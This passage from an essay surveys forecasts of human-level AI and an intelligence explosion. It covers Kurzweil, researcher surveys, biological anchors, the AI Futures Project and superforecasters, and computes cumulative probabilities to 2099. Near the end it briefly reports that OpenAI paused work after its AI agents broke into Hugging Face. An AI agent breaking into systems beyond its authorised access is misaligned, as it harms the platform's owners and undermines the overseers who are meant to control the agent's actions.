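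In his 2024 book, Kurzweil kept his main dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts notes that he has also bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that Kurzweil now also expects medicine to add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes by around 2032. Gefen points out that most of the relevant treatments are still in cell studies, animal trials or early human research. Kurzweil has done worst on this kind of forecast, and slow clinical trials could delay these gains even if he is right about AI.

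### Sceptics who expected too little

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nineteen years later.

Recent forecasts of slow progress have been proved wrong sooner. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years early, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and the cognitive scientist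 Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and expected it to take another decade to make them work. Karpathy changed his mind that December after trying some newer ones, and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin had been preparing a piece on why people were pushing back their forecasts for AGI, and calls it perhaps the worst-timed thing he has published.

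Prominent optimists have also made wrong predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions whose deadlines have passed, and four of them failed. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code. The fifth prediction, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. Five predictions chosen for their fame are a poor sample, but they show that some bold predictions have failed despite recent progress.

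The size of the errors also matters. In March 2025, Amodei gave his prediction three to six months to come true. Fourteen months later, AI was writing over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved, although that is only one company and it is unusually keen on using AI. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what AI executives promised in six months took six to 18 months. The researchers' estimate of 2054 was off by much more.

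### What researchers say when asked

Surveys include forecasts from people other than the most outspoken forecasters. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that 170 of the 549 people they surveyed in 2012 and 2013 replied. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 50 percent chance by a date between 2040 and 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

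AI Impacts has run a larger survey several times. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and 2,778 replied, or about 14 percent. AI Impacts used two descriptions of human-level AI and gave each to different people:

- "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- "Full automation of labor" means that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

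Both descriptions concern what machines could do, so neither requires companies to have replaced any workers. The dates given for a 50 percent chance were decades apart in every round, even though the two descriptions sound almost equivalent.

| Survey | Replies | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
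| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap in the 2023 forecasts makes little sense. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would remain out of reach until 2116, especially since the machines would also be doing AI research throughout that time. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the respondents really expected people to develop such machines and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

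One possible explanation is that, before the question about occupations, AI Impacts asked about particular jobs, including one that respondents expected to be among the last machines could do. Thinking about the hardest job probably produces a later date than thinking about tasks in general. The form of the answer also affects the dates. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent and others for the chance by a given year, and the second group has tended to give answers that imply later dates.

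Wording can have much larger effects, because few people have a precise number in mind before someone asks for one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when they answered as a percentage. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

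Researchers who worry about AI might also be more willing to answer the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts found that most groups responded at similar rates, but it could not check whether people who didn't respond held different opinions from those who did.

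The surveys are still useful as a record of how opinion changes. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers have since grown more worried. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* described a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

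### From a lifetime of thought to the whole of evolution

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of asking experts for one. The best-known example is Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and when someone would be able and willing to buy that much.

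Her low estimate assumes that a machine could learn as efficiently as a child. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations. Her high estimate, 10^41, is the number of operations performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Most of her estimates lie between these figures and are based on the size of neural network that might match a brain and the amount of data needed to train it. She combined them with forecasts of cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040.

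Developers passed 10^24 operations in 2022 without transforming the economy, so the lowest estimate was too low, at least for the methods of the time. How much the remaining range, from 10^24 to 10^41, affects the date depends on how fast compute grows. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, as recent estimates for training and algorithms together imply, crossing that range takes less than 12 years. If compute grows only because chips get cheaper, doubling every three years, it takes about 170 years. Cotra's method therefore gives an early date mainly if spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at the present rapid pace for long enough.

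### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

The AI Futures Project extrapolates from what AI systems can already do. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. In their own forecasts, its members were much less certain about the timing. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Eli Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

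Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR's assessment of Anthropic. If AI caused four-fifths of the 1.9-fold speed-up, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its previous rate. They had given an AI-caused speed-up of that size less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

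The forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| What they extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher |
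|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in AI systems' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Rising benefit to research from each gain in benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

Most of the methods use recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If nostalgebraist is right that better training methods caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, there is no longer a basis for the February date. A straight-line extrapolation of research judgement would still hold, since it assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever caused it. But forecasters would still have to decide how much judgement an AI system needs before it can replace every researcher, and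 nobody has seen a system do that.

Other forecasts also give early dates. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, complete research projects that take people months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland's record gives these dates some weight, since Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. But the dates for that scenario's hardest predictions, about fully automated research and what follows, have not yet arrived.

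### Forecasters with a track record

On prediction platforms, anyone can make a forecast and the site combines the results. One question on Metaculus is when the first general AI will arrive. To count, the AI must pass a demanding Turing test and assemble a model car from instructions, among other things. In 2020 the median forecast was about fifty years away, but by early 2025 it was around 2031. The model car requirement makes this partly a forecast about robots, so an AI that automated all office work might not count.

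Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about politics and economics. Their skill has not carried over well to AI. In a 2022 tournament they gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave 8.6 percent. Todd compared forecasts from a later period and found the same ranking. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and AI executives were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July.

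Forecasters did better on slower-moving parts of the economy. Todd and most others correctly expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now. This record suggests that forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities more than the speed of its economic effects.

A single year of accurate forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy over the long run. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey in which forecasters predicted 2025's benchmark scores roughly correctly but underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people with short and long timelines did about equally well, so the results do not favour 2030 over a much later date.

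The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For its April and May 2026 round, it defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a person. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on scoring such forecasts. The superforecasters' median was 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

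These dates are about twenty years later than those of the AI Futures Project, and they deserve some weight because the panel is broader and was not brought together by a belief in early AGI. But AI was already ahead of the panel's short-term forecasts. Its members expected AI to manage software tasks 3 to 4 hours long with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and Todd says it had reached 3 hours in April.

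Lee contrasts the panel's definition with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which ends its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI. Benaich scores his own predictions, and judged two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Nobody will be able to score the AGI prediction fairly without a definition.

### Human-level AI and an explosion

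Nearly all of these dates are for human-level AI or something close to it. An intelligence explosion needs a separate forecast. If someone gives an 80 percent chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a 50 percent chance that an explosion would follow it by that date, the chance of both is 40 percent. The total chance of an explosion would be a little higher, because AI that excels only at AI research might start one before it matches people at other work.

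Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon superintelligence would follow machines that could do most jobs. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that it would follow within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Most thus expected superintelligence eventually but doubted that it would come suddenly.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of the researchers it surveyed about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which a feedback loop leads to AI systems doing nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. A little over half gave the argument at least an "about even" chance of being broadly correct. Because that category started at 41 percent, the result shows that researchers took the argument seriously but doesn't show that most of them believed it.

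*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who generally agreed that AI could come to improve itself but disagreed about when. The paper describes an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". Steady exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so people could accept that description and still doubt that the rate itself would rise.

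*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the path from human-level AI to superintelligence as a separate problem with its own bottlenecks, and warns that forecasts are especially unreliable once AI improves itself. Forecasters have thousands of benchmark results to learn from, but no past intelligence explosion to study.

### Seventy-three years of small chances

A long horizon can turn a small yearly chance into a large total. Suppose that in every year from 2027 to 2099, an intelligence explosion has the same chance p of starting if it has not started already. The chance of getting through all 73 years without one is (1 − p)^73, so the chance of at least one is

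1 − (1 − p)^73.

| Chance each year | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2050 | By the end of 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 11% | 31% |
| 1% | 8.6% | 21% | 52% |
| 3% | 24% | 52% | 89% |

Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely before 2100 must therefore believe that the yearly chance will average well under 1 percent, which is a stronger claim than doubting that an explosion will happen soon. But the table doesn't show which row is right, and someone who believes a lasting obstacle makes an explosion impossible should put the chance at zero in every year.

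The yearly chance is also unlikely to stay constant. Spending on chips, the supply of training data and the number of AI researchers are all changing quickly, and companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets for decades. The yearly chance may therefore be higher over the next ten years than over the sixty after them. If it were 5 percent until 2036 and 0.5 percent after that, the total by 2099 would be 56 percent. A constant 1.13 percent a year would give the same total, but the chance by 2036 would be 11 percent instead of 40 percent.

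Nobody knows the true yearly chance of an intelligence explosion, and that uncertainty changes the total. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 3 percent. Over 73 years, the lower rate gives a 7 percent chance and the higher rate 89 percent, for an average of 48 percent. Applying the average yearly rate of 1.55 percent would instead give 68 percent, which is too high because at 3 percent a year an explosion would probably come early, so the later years add little to the total. If twenty years passed without an explosion, the chance that 3 percent was the right rate would fall from 50 to about 36 percent. Each year without one should therefore lower the forecast for the next, unless other evidence raises it.

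War could lower the yearly chance of a singularity by destroying chip factories or cutting off exports, especially from Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. It would do less to stop a software-driven intelligence explosion, which could run on chips companies already own. A military race could also make governments push AI research harder. Regulation could slow development by limiting the size of training runs or requiring safety tests before a company lets AI systems take over its research.

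A temporary pause only slightly lowers the chance of an intelligence explosion this century if the annual chance afterwards is the same as before. If the annual chance is 1 percent, a complete ten-year halt lowers the chance by 2099 from 52 to 47 percent; if it is 3 percent, the halt lowers it from 89 to 85 percent. To prevent an explosion this century, an agreement would have to last for most of the century or permanently change how companies develop AI.

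Many supporters of a slowdown want to delay advanced AI rather than prevent it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the Trump administration rejected a national pause because China would not join. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.
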